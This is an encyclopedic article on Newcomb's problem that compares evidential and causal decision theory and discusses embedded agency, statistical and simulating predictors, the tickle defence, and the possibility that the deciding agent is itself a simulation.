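# Embedded Prediction and Newcomb-Style Predictors

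## Newcomb's problem and predictors that belong to the world

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what each option will lead to. The agent, who may be a person or a program, faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record examined the agent and forecast this choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast, and nobody can now change what is in the boxes.

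| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin David Kruskal, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published the first analysis in 1969. In March 1974, Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's tally of the first 148 letters from readers. Of these, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and 22 proposed some form of cheating or thought the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers lean towards two boxes. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike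 and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey in which 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% one; by 2020 the figures were 39.0% and 31.2%.

### Two ways to value a choice

Both camps accept the payoff table and the predictor's record. They disagree about which probabilities to multiply the payoffs by. Write *a* for an act, *s* for a state of the opaque box (full or empty) and u(a, s) for the money that results. Evidential decision theory, or EDT, values an act by

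V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

where P(s | a) is the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. The best act on this view is the one that would be the best news. Causal decision theory, or CDT, values an act by its expected effects and holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The contents of the box are fixed in that sense, so here the formula becomes

U(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

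According to Everitt and colleagues, the only dispute is over whether to use P(s | a) or P(s). Philosophers have formulated CDT in several other ways, some using "if I were to do this, that would happen" conditionals and others using hypotheses about what depends on what, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they all give the same verdict in Newcomb's problem.

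Now suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice the agent makes. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives the standard sums for EDT:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(two boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

With R = 0.9, the expected value is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher value whenever R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005. A predictor barely more accurate than a coin flip is enough because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. For a small prize x and a large prize z, the threshold is ½ + x/(2z), so if the large prize is only ten times the small one, the predictor's accuracy must exceed 0.55.

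For CDT, let q be the agent's probability, while deliberating, that the million is already in the box. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever q is, and R does not appear in the calculation. The same conclusion follows from the table without probabilities, since the payoff in the lower row is higher in both columns. Decision theorists call this the dominance argument.

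The low threshold is a little awkward for one-boxers, since anyone who takes one box at an accuracy of 0.99 because of the calculations above has no obvious reason to stop at 0.6. Yet Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at 0.6, and many people who one-box against a near-perfect predictor may be inclined to do so. Neal thinks Nozick misjudged how people would behave, and points out that philosophers often discuss the problem with a predictor who is right only 90% of the time.

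Two-boxers do not think they can outwit the predictor. In his reply to the letters, Nozick insisted that they fully expect to leave with $1,000 and still think they chose well, because the other box was empty and taking it alone would have left them with nothing. The usual retort is "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?", which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) quotes as the standard case for EDT. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem is an odd one that rewards irrationality. They can also accept the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's point that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, even if one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are in place.

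Nozick offered a case against EDT in which treating one's own act as evidence looks absurd. A man knows that his father was either S, who died young of an inherited disease, or T, who did not carry it. The gene for the disease also inclines people toward scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be a sign that S was his father, so he chooses baseball. His choice of career doesn't affect who his father was, and Nozick called the man's reasoning "perfectly wild".

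Nozick also warned, in the same reply, that the parallel does not settle Newcomb's problem, because whatever makes one case easy and the other hard might also justify different answers. Self-knowledge may be one such difference. The man already knows that he leans towards scholarship, and the leaning is evidence about the gene whichever career he picks. A careful follower of EDT may therefore find that the choice itself adds no evidence, and go to graduate school. Newcomb's problem rules out this reasoning by stipulation. Neal's version of the condition is that nothing the agent knows while deliberating, including its own inclinations, should change its estimate of how likely the predictor is to be right, given the choice. Whether a real predictor could satisfy that condition depends a good deal on how it works.

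### What causes what

A causal diagram makes the disagreement easier to see. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The usual diagram for Newcomb's problem starts with an earlier state of the agent, its predisposition to take one box or two. One arrow runs from the predisposition to the prediction, because the predictor examined the agent in that state, and another runs to the choice. The prediction and the choice each have an arrow to the payoff. No arrow runs from the choice to the prediction, because the prediction was made before the choice.

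MacDermott and colleagues describe EDT and CDT as two operations on this diagram. An agent who follows EDT conditions on its choice. One-boxing is evidence of a one-boxing predisposition, which is evidence that the predictor expected one-boxing, so the agent infers backwards along one arrow and forwards along the other. An agent who follows CDT intervenes on its choice. It imagines something outside the diagram fixing the choice, and deletes the arrow from predisposition to choice. The choice is then no longer evidence about the prediction, and P(s | a) becomes P(s).

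The statistician Arvid Sjölander gave a more detailed version in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026). He writes EDT as maximising E(U | A = a), the average payoff among agents who in fact do *a*, and CDT as maximising E(U(a)), the average payoff if an intervention made every agent do *a*. He also splits the predisposition into three parts: background factors such as age and education, the decision theory the agent follows, and the agent's model of the situation. All three influence the choice, and the first two also influence the prediction directly.

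The effect of decision theory on the prediction matters most. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who can teach one decision theory to a whole population, and he compares the theories by how much money people make on average. He assumes that the agents have accurate models and that the predictor is good enough for EDT agents to one-box. CDT agents then always gain the small prize x, but if the predictor is more likely by Δ to expect two-boxing in their population, they lose Δ × z on average, where z is the large prize. CDT does better only if Δ is below x/z, which is 0.001 with the standard payoffs. If the predictor uses only age and education, teaching people a new theory doesn't change the predictions, so Δ is zero and the two-boxers do better. They end up much poorer if the predictor can detect how people decide. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, because Sjölander compares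 ways of deciding that were in place before the forecast, while the original dispute is about an act that comes after it.

### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

The diagram only makes sense if the predictor is part of the physical world. Neal lists this among the conditions of the problem, along with the predictor not seeing the future directly. The forecast of such an embedded predictor is an event with causes, such as the examination of the agent, and effects, such as a million dollars in a box. An external predictor is an imagined observer outside the world whose forecasts affect nothing in it. Even if it foresaw the agent's choice perfectly, there would be no Newcomb's problem, because no money would depend on its forecast.

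The agent is also part of the world, and much of the standard theory of rational choice leaves this out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold in his head every game it might be, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice is a fact about that world, so she has no function to feed inputs into. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

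The mathematical ideal of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions. It gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler worlds count for more, and it takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Every world it considers is computable, but no program could carry out AIXI's own full calculation. In this sense the agent is larger than any world it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because it assumes that no event in the environment can overwrite its policy.

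An agent of this kind has trouble even representing an embedded predictor. No world on AIXI's list has the computing power to run AIXI, so none contains a predictor that calculates exactly what AIXI will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on work that had to widen the list before such an agent could consider worlds containing another AIXI. The dualistic theory also doesn't specify which probabilities to use in Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues observe that in the dualistic picture the environment has access only to the agent's actions, so a single function from acts to probabilities of outcomes is enough, and it is usually clear what that function should be. In Newcomb's problem, it could give either the conditional probabilities of EDT or the interventional ones of CDT.

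The world that contains Emmy can also contain models of her. Demski and Garrabrant point out that she is smaller than her world, so the rest of it can hold copies of her, agents much like her, or good enough simulations of her. Her parts are also ordinary parts of the world, which others can measure and keep records about. Other agents have reasons to do so, since they form beliefs about her in order to predict her. Meulemans and colleagues argue that she, in turn, cannot predict them accurately unless she takes those beliefs into account.

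Everitt and colleagues note that with high enough stakes, a predictor only slightly better than chance creates a Newcomb-like problem. They suggest that employers act as such predictors when they judge whether a worker is trustworthy, as do parents when they guess what their children intend. A predictor could do far better with a program, because it may have the program's source code. However, Neal reports the philosopher Bermúdez's view that no real situation proposed so far is a true Newcomb problem, and that nobody has convincingly explained how a rational agent would come to hold the probabilities the problem requires.

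### How embedded predictors differ

Nozick says little about how the predictor works, and embedded predictors can use very different methods to predict an agent's choice. One might look up what people of the same age and education chose in the past, while another might simulate the agent's deliberation step by step. An agent who knows which method the predictor used may have evidence about the forecast before choosing.

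It also matters whether the agent learns the prediction. The diagram has no arrow from prediction to choice only because the agent has not heard the forecast. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if the agent has resolved to do the opposite of whatever forecast it hears, the predictor cannot announce a correct one. If the agent would instead go along with more than one forecast, the predictor can steer it by choosing which one to announce. The agent can defend itself by settling beforehand on a policy, a rule for how to respond to each thing it might hear.

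Even if the predictor doesn't reveal its forecast, an agent with more computing power than the predictor might work it out before choosing. If the predictor has more computing power, it can follow the agent's reasoning to its end. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever halt, and this limits how well any predictor can forecast an agent's choices.

Finally, an agent that knows its own program might deduce its choice before making it. This is a problem for EDT in particular, because EDT evaluates each act using probabilities conditional on that act. If the agent is certain it will not perform an act, the formula for those probabilities gives zero divided by zero.

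## Predictors that use statistics, and agents who know the method

A predictor can be accurate without following anyone's reasoning. Suppose that half of all people have some trait T, and that 90% of people with T one-box, compared with 10% of the rest. The predictor checks each agent only for T, puts the million in the opaque box if the agent has it, and leaves the box empty otherwise. Out of every 100 agents, 50 will one-box, and 45 of those 50 have T, so the predictor is right about 90% of the one-boxers. It is also right about 90% of the two-boxers, because 45 of those 50 lack T. This accuracy is well above 0.5005, the threshold above which EDT favours one-boxing.

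### Building a statistical predictor

Neal explains how somebody could build such a predictor today, in answer to Bermúdez's complaint that nobody has described a real Newcomb problem. His predictor sorts people into groups, using facts about their past and a harmless physical examination. One example is people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are shorter than 180 cm and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Four yes-or-no facts like these give 16 groups. The facts need not influence the choice. Height probably doesn't, but it is evidence of a person's sex, which might.

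The predictor also needs to know how many people in each group one-box. Asking them isn't reliable, because people often choose differently when the situation is real. So the predictor stages fake trials. It tells a sample of people that it has some accuracy R, perhaps bribing others to vouch for its record, and watches what they do. If it can't predict their choices with accuracy R, it repeats the trial with new people and a lower R until its claim is true. Neal notes that the scheme would require ample funds and a willingness to act unethically.

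Neal wants the predictor to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% to a group in which 55% do. A predictor that chooses the majority option in each group is correct for 89% of two-boxers but only 73% of one-boxers. If it instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger one, it is correct for 77% of both. In another of his examples, 40% of people in one group one-box and nobody outside it does. With a tenth of the population in that group, the accuracy reaches 94%.

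These populations are invented, and nobody has run the scheme. The closest thing to data is a 1992 experiment that Neal discusses. The psychologists Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that an MIT program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the same session, and that it had so far correctly predicted 92% of one-boxers and 83% of two-boxers. 65% of them took one box. The program did not exist, and the stakes were only about a dollar. But when Shafir and Tversky looked back at the answers, they found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Those figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, since they picked it using the same 40 people, but it could lose most of its edge over chance and still meet the threshold.

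### What the agent knows about the method

A predictor's record is a fact about people in general. Before an agent can use it in EDT's formula, she has to believe that it applies to her. This is why Neal requires that nothing she knows should change the chance that the prediction is right, given the act:

P(C | one box, B) = P(C | two boxes, B) = R

where C is the event that the prediction is right and B is everything the agent knows while deliberating, including her past, her mood and how her thinking has gone so far.

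In the trait example, the condition holds for an agent who has no idea whether she has T. If she one-boxes, she has a 90% chance of the million, so the EDT values are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. If she knows that she has T and that the predictor looks only at T, she knows the million is in the box whatever she does. The values become $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for two, so EDT favours two-boxing. If she knows that she lacks T, the values are $0 and $1,000, and EDT still favours two-boxing. The condition no longer holds once she knows whether she has T. For example, an agent who knows she has T is certain that the prediction is right if she one-boxes and wrong if she two-boxes.

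With the standard prizes, she has to be about 99.99% sure of her trait before EDT recommends two-boxing. Suppose she is 99% sure that she has T before she considers what her choice might reveal, and the 90% and 10% figures still apply to her. Two-boxing would be evidence that she lacks T and would lower her confidence to about 92%. One-boxing is then worth about $999,000 and two-boxing about $918,000, so EDT still recommends one-boxing.

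Neal calculates what agents should believe in several versions of his scenario. The figures below are for a predictor that uses two groups and has an accuracy of 0.7. An agent who doesn't know what fraction of a group one-boxes starts by treating every fraction as equally likely.

| What the agent knows | Her probability that the prediction is right | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Her group, and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it | That frequency if she one-boxes; one minus it if she two-boxes | No |
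| Everything about the method, but not which group she is in | 0.7 | Yes |
| Her group, and that the two groups are equally large, but not how people in them choose | 0.7 | Yes |
| The same, but the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population | About 0.72 in the larger group, 0.63 in the smaller | Only roughly |
| Her group, one of two equally large ones, and a private fact about herself that divides people 80 to 20 | About 0.73 if she is in the majority, 0.56 if not | No |

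An agent who knows her group can still treat her choice as evidence of what the predictor expected. In the trait example, the choice is a clue to which group she belongs to. Here she already knows her group but not what its members tend to do, and her own choice is a small sample of their behavior. If she one-boxes, it becomes more likely that her group leans towards one-boxing, and so that the predictor, which has surveyed the group, expected her to one-box.

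This evidence disappears if she knows the group's habits too. Neal takes an example from a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty, as if she could see into it.

Neal regards private knowledge as the greatest threat to his condition. An agent might have had an unusual upbringing, or might think of an argument so clever that she doubts the predictor has allowed for people like her. The predictor can reduce this risk by keeping its groups secret. The condition is also stricter than it needs to be for EDT and CDT to conflict. In the worst case that Neal tabulates, the agent belongs to the smaller group and has strong expectations about how both groups behave. Her probability that the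 prediction is right is 0.769 if she one-boxes but only 0.287 if she two-boxes. Her expected payoff is still higher if she one-boxes ($769,000) than if she two-boxes ($714,000), so the two theories still disagree.

### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has enough self-knowledge to bring EDT into line with CDT. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains why this is called the "tickle" defence of EDT, using an example in which you feel a tickle in your little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once you know whether you feel the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box. Nobody can count on having such a tickle, but Eells thought that knowing one's own beliefs and desires has the same effect. Philosophers call this knowledge a "metatickle".

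The usual illustration has the same structure as Nozick's case of the would-be scholar: a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the argument step by step. Let G be the gene, M a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, A the act of smoking and S the state of having cancer. Eells's premise is that G can affect what a rational agent does only through her beliefs and desires. Once M is given, the gene makes no further difference to the act:

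P(A | M, G) = P(A | M, not G)

Statistical independence runs in both directions, so the act makes no difference to the probability of the gene:

P(G | M, A) = P(G | M, not A)

Smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the gene. Therefore P(S | A, M) = P(S | M), and for an agent who knows M, EDT's formula gives the same values as CDT's. She smokes if she enjoys it, and by the same reasoning she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

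Much of the criticism concerns the premise. A common cause could also influence the rule by which people decide. Eells set this possibility aside because he assumed that rational people all use the correct rule. Neal replies that careful people have disagreed about the correct rule for decades, so many of them must be mistaken. The philosopher Arif Ahmed dismisses the possibility because a gene that makes people smoke would also do so among people who have never heard of the correlation, and for them EDT and CDT agree. Neal asks us to imagine instead that everyone knows about the correlation, knows that smoking is harmless and wants to smoke. If smokers still get more cancer, the common cause must be working through their decision rules.

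Newcomb's problem is much like that. Its conditions give everybody the same beliefs about the set-up and the same desire for money, so an agent who examines her beliefs and desires won't find anything that separates one-boxers from two-boxers. Ahmed himself makes a related point about two people who share a chancy way of deliberating. Neither could tell from her inclinations at each stage where the process will end, and she can find out only by deciding.

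Huttegger describes a different difficulty, raised by Brian Skyrms. Even if Eells's premise is true, the agent has to acquire her self-knowledge by deliberating, and she may get stuck on the way. In Skyrms's model, she moves towards whichever act currently looks better, and her choice becomes weaker evidence about the box as she grows surer of what she will do. If she starts out undecided, one-boxing looks better, so she leans towards it, and the gap between P(full | one box) and P(full | two boxes) shrinks. When the gap is down to 0.001, both acts have the same value and she stops, almost but not completely sure that she will one-box. To fix this, Huttegger lets her keep examining herself at this point. The gap then closes completely and she ends up taking both boxes. He doesn't think this reconciles the two theories in every case, and Khan shows that it can fail in problems where each choice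 makes the other look better.

*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) objects more bluntly that the defence "only solves the problem by dismissing it". If the agent's self-knowledge always removed the evidence, EDT and CDT would never disagree. The trait example suggests that this objection is about right, because the defence helps only an agent who can tell that she has T, and such an agent is no longer in a Newcomb problem.

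### The case for taking both boxes

Neal thinks that an agent who faces a statistical predictor should take both boxes, even when she knows nothing that would make EDT recommend it too. He takes a different view of predictors that simulate the agent. He believes everyone agrees that one should smoke if the gene works through desire, and he sees no good reason to judge differently if it works through the decision rule. He then removes the personal prediction from the problem, because he suspects it confuses people.

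In his impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single forecast for the whole population. It estimates the fraction q of people who would one-box. If q is above one half, everybody's opaque box contains the million, and otherwise everybody's is empty. Take all the adults of Toronto as the population, and suppose each agent knows that q is either 0.8 or 0.2, but not which. An agent who thinks the two equally likely, and sees herself as a typical Torontonian, should reason that

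P(q = 0.8 | one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same calculation, two-boxing gives a probability of 0.8 that the boxes are empty. The expected values under EDT are $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing. Yet all the boxes in Toronto have the same contents, so the two-boxers leave with exactly $1,000 more than the one-boxers, and the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument does not support one-boxing here.

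The trait example has the same structure, with two-boxers getting $1,000 more than one-boxers within each group. Among people with T, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. Among people without it, they get $0 and $1,000. One-boxers average $900,000 overall and two-boxers $101,000, but only because 90% of one-boxers have T, compared with 10% of two-boxers. One-boxing doesn't give anyone the trait. A follower of EDT can accept all of this and reply that an agent who doesn't know whether she has T can't compare herself only with people in her own group.

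Neal attributes the appeal of one-boxing partly to how obscure the causes are in any realistic case. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet and reading. The predictor reaches an accuracy of 0.8, perhaps by using church membership lists or bowling scores. An agent in this town can't picture all the ways her choice and the prediction might be connected. Neal argues that if she knew the connections in full, she would see that she should take both boxes, and that since this is true whatever the connections are, she should take both without knowing them.

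The philosopher John Pollock made the same argument with a single gene and a $500 test for it. The agent would take both boxes whatever the test showed, so she should save her money and take both now. Ahmed answers that her choice is evidence about what is in the box before the test but not after it. Anyone who assumes that this makes no practical difference is already assuming that EDT is false.

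Neal thinks that in the corresponding smoking case, a follower of EDT would pay for the test and then smoke regardless of the result, which he finds clearly irrational. In the trait example, one-boxing without a test is worth $900,000. With a test, the agent will take both boxes and can expect ½ × $1,001,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $501,000, provided that agreeing to the test is not itself evidence about T. She would therefore refuse the test even if it were free. Refusing free information about the contents of the box is almost as odd as paying for useless information, so a version of Neal's complaint still applies.

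### How much more the predictor knows than the agent

In the trait example, EDT favours one-boxing only while the predictor has information about the agent's choice that she lacks. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves a general result of this kind. He assumes that the predictor shares the agent's prior beliefs and has all of her data, and usually more. The predictor uses these data to calculate a probability ω that she will one-box, then tosses a biased coin to fill the box with probability ω.

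Let c be the agent's own probability that she will one-box. She doesn't know ω, but her average estimate of it must equal c. If she expected the better-informed predictor to arrive at a higher number on average, she ought to have raised her own already. Let σ² be the variance of ω, a measure of how widely she thinks it might differ from c. The probability that she one-boxes and finds the million is the average of ω², which is c² + σ². Dividing by c gives the chance of a full box if she one-boxes, and a similar step gives the chance if she two-boxes:

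P(full | one box) = c + σ²/c

P(full | two boxes) = c − σ²/(1 − c)

The difference between them is σ²/(c(1 − c)). With a small prize x and a large prize z, one-boxing has at least as high an expected value by EDT's formula if and only if

x/z ≤ σ²/(c(1 − c))

The quantity c(1 − c) measures how unsure the agent is about her own choice, so the right-hand side is the share of that uncertainty she expects the predictor's extra data to remove. With the standard prizes, a share of 0.1% is enough.

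Suppose the predictor in the trait example used Hoang's coin. For an agent who doesn't know her trait, ω is either 0.9 or 0.1, c is 0.5 and σ² is 0.16. The share is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, and one-boxing wins easily. If she learns that she has T, her estimate rises to 0.9, the same as the predictor's, so σ² is zero and two-boxing wins. Hoang shows that two-boxing wins against any predictor with the same data as the agent, however large the opaque prize is. As the predictor comes close to knowing everything about her choice, the share approaches 1, and one-boxing eventually wins for any fixed pair of prizes in which the opaque one is larger.

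An agent who has more data than the predictor can work out ω for herself. Then only the coin toss is uncertain, and two-boxing is better as long as the coin is independent of her choice. With human agents, each side usually has some data the other lacks. The predictor may have surveyed thousands of people, while the agent has her private thoughts. Hoang expects the same pattern to hold in this case but doesn't prove it.

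### What "accurate" means

All these calculations use separate success rates for one-boxers and two-boxers. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that "highly accurate" need only mean that the predictor is usually right overall. Suppose that 90% of people two-box and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody. It is right 90% of the time, but wrong about every one-boxer, and the opaque box is always empty. EDT then values one-boxing at $0 and two-boxing at $1,000. Levi concluded that the usual description of the problem leaves the answer indeterminate. Neal replies that it is natural to require the same accuracy for both kinds of agent, since this reflects the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each option.

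Unequal accuracy can also make EDT's advice less attractive. Neal considers a predictor that is correct for 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. One-boxing raises the chance of the million from 10% to 20%, so EDT recommends it, with an expected payoff of $200,000 against $101,000 for two-boxing. But the agent would have to give up $1,000 while believing that the other box is probably empty. Neal doubts that everyone who professes EDT would one-box.

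Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the problem runs together two different games. Write y for the agent's choice and g for the prediction. A player they call Fearful assumes that

P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y)

where the predictor fixes P(g | y), which is its accuracy, and the agent fixes P(y). Fearful should take one box. A player they call Realist assumes that the choice is independent of the prediction:

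P(y, g) = P(y) · P(g)

Here the agent fixes P(y), the predictor fixes P(g), and Realist should take both boxes. The two sets of assumptions can't both be true. For instance, if the agent two-boxes with probability ¾ whatever the prediction was, the predictor can't be perfect. The same contradiction arises at almost any level of accuracy. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant and that the paradox disappears once someone specifies which game is being played.

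The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect whether the two games conflict, but it does affect what Fearful should do. In a fuller version of the paper, Fearful should take one box only if the predictor is accurate enough. Neal also objects that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, a predictor with some skill. Two-boxers don't need Realist's assumption, because CDT's use of P(s) requires only that the act not influence what is in the box, and the two can still have a strong statistical link. Wolpert and Benford count it as an advantage that their solution doesn't use causation, but without causation they can't state the view that causal decision theorists hold.

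## Predictors that simulate the agent

A predictor that sorts people into groups can be right fairly often, but it could hardly be right 9,999 times out of 10,000. A person's choice may depend on whether she recalls an old memory at the right moment or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation, and a survey of other people wouldn't reveal either. Neal argues that a predictor that accurate would have to measure the agent's brain in great detail and simulate her thoughts, along with the room she is thinking in. It would run the simulation faster than real life and fill the boxes according to the simulated person's choice before the real person began to deliberate.

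### Why accurate prediction may need a copy

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a similar conclusion by asking what an agent could base a choice on. In the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson (2005) imagines someone standing in front of the boxes, annoyed with the predictor, who is reminded of Andrew, a counsellor who once caught him hiding candy bars at Camp Kirkville. He counts 27 letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", which is an odd number, and takes only one box because that would be an odd thing to do. To foresee this, the predictor would need to know about the memory, the annoyance and the whim of counting letters. Any other memory or feeling could have settled the choice instead, so anyone who can reliably predict the choice can predict everything else about him. Aaronson calls the problem "you-complete", by analogy with the problems in complexity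 theory whose solution would also solve every other problem in their class.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) adds that he sees no operational difference between a perfect predictor of a person and a second copy of her. If two things respond to every situation exactly as she would, no test can show that one is the person and the other only a model.

A reader of the blog post objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, so it might need to model only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the agent could make her choice depend on the rest of her brain if she wanted to. Another reader doubted that people, with their limited computing power, can base a choice on any aspect of their experience they like. The first reader pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor could just check whether a person had heard of it and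 accepted it.

These objections seem right about most people. Someone who has favoured one-boxing for years, and doesn't decide by counting letters, is easy to predict. Aaronson's argument is more convincing for a predictor that is reliable with everyone, including people who decide on a whim. Neal claims only that some people would be unpredictable without a detailed simulation.

Nobody knows whether such a simulation is possible. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect one, because the no-cloning theorem forbids copying an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. But thinking may depend only on coarser features of the brain, which a predictor could measure well enough. Neal guesses that the predictor could create a conscious being quite similar to the agent, but that for some people this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently. A program is much easier to simulate,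 since the predictor can copy it exactly and run the copy on a faster computer. Neal sets that case aside, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

### The agent who may be the simulation

If the simulation is good enough, the simulated person has the same thoughts and experiences as the real one. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, concludes that anyone deliberating in front of the boxes cannot know that she is not the simulation. He had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. Aaronson thought of the idea independently. He notes that the agent can't find out which one she is by pinching herself, because the simulated person does the same thing with the same result.

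This matters for CDT because the simulated person's choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, without backward causation. The table, adapted from Neal, shows how much the real person receives. An "instance" is either the real person or the simulated one.

| | She is real; the simulation one-boxes | She is real; the simulation two-boxes | She is the simulation; the real person one-boxes | She is the simulation; the real person two-boxes |
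|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

If she is real, one-boxing costs $1,000 whatever the simulation did. If she is the simulation, it earns the real person $1,000,000 whatever that person goes on to do. Neither act is better in every column, so the dominance argument for two-boxing no longer applies. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the real person to have the money. Then

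U(one box) − U(two boxes) = ½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,500

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, whether or not the other instance chooses as the agent does. The probability s that she is the simulation doesn't have to be 50% either. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever s × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × 1,000, which is true for any s above about 0.1%.

EDT also recommends one-boxing, by a margin of $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. When R is close to 1, this is about twice CDT's margin, because EDT includes the gain from the other instance's likely one-boxing, while CDT counts only the gain each instance causes. If both instances one-box, the two gains of $499,500 add up to $999,000.

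Nozick strengthened the case for two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box. The friend isn't allowed to advise the agent, but he would tell her to take both boxes whatever he saw, so she should take both. Neal replies that if she is the simulation, the friend may not be there. If he is there and understands the situation, he will tell her to take one box, presumably because he can't rule out being simulated himself.

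Neal uses this result to defend CDT. If only a simulation could be nearly perfect at predicting the agent's choice, one-boxing against such a predictor is rational under CDT as well as EDT. Many people's feeling that one-boxing must be right in this case would then be no reason to prefer EDT.

### What the argument assumes

The argument relies on functionalism, the view that whether something is conscious depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. Someone who rejects functionalism may think the simulation would be a "zombie", which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. In that case, the agent knows she is not the simulation, because she knows she has experiences. Neal thinks she should then treat the predictor like one that relies on statistics, and take both boxes, though he doesn't argue for this.

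Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, suggest an approach that doesn't require a conscious simulation. Whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. If so, an agent who is sure that the prediction will match her act might treat the prediction as a copy of herself, however the predictor made it. This avoids the zombie problem, but she would have to take seriously the possibility that she is something with no experiences.

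The two instances must also be unable to tell their situations apart. If the real person could detect a difference, she would know that she was real and, following CDT, would take both boxes. A simulated person who noticed the difference would take only one so that the predictor would fill it, and the prediction would be wrong. Neal concedes that the agent's uncertainty may break the rules of the problem, under which she knows the set-up and the boxes are already full or empty when she decides. He thinks anyone who insists on those rules should conclude that a Newcomb problem with a near-perfect predictor is impossible.

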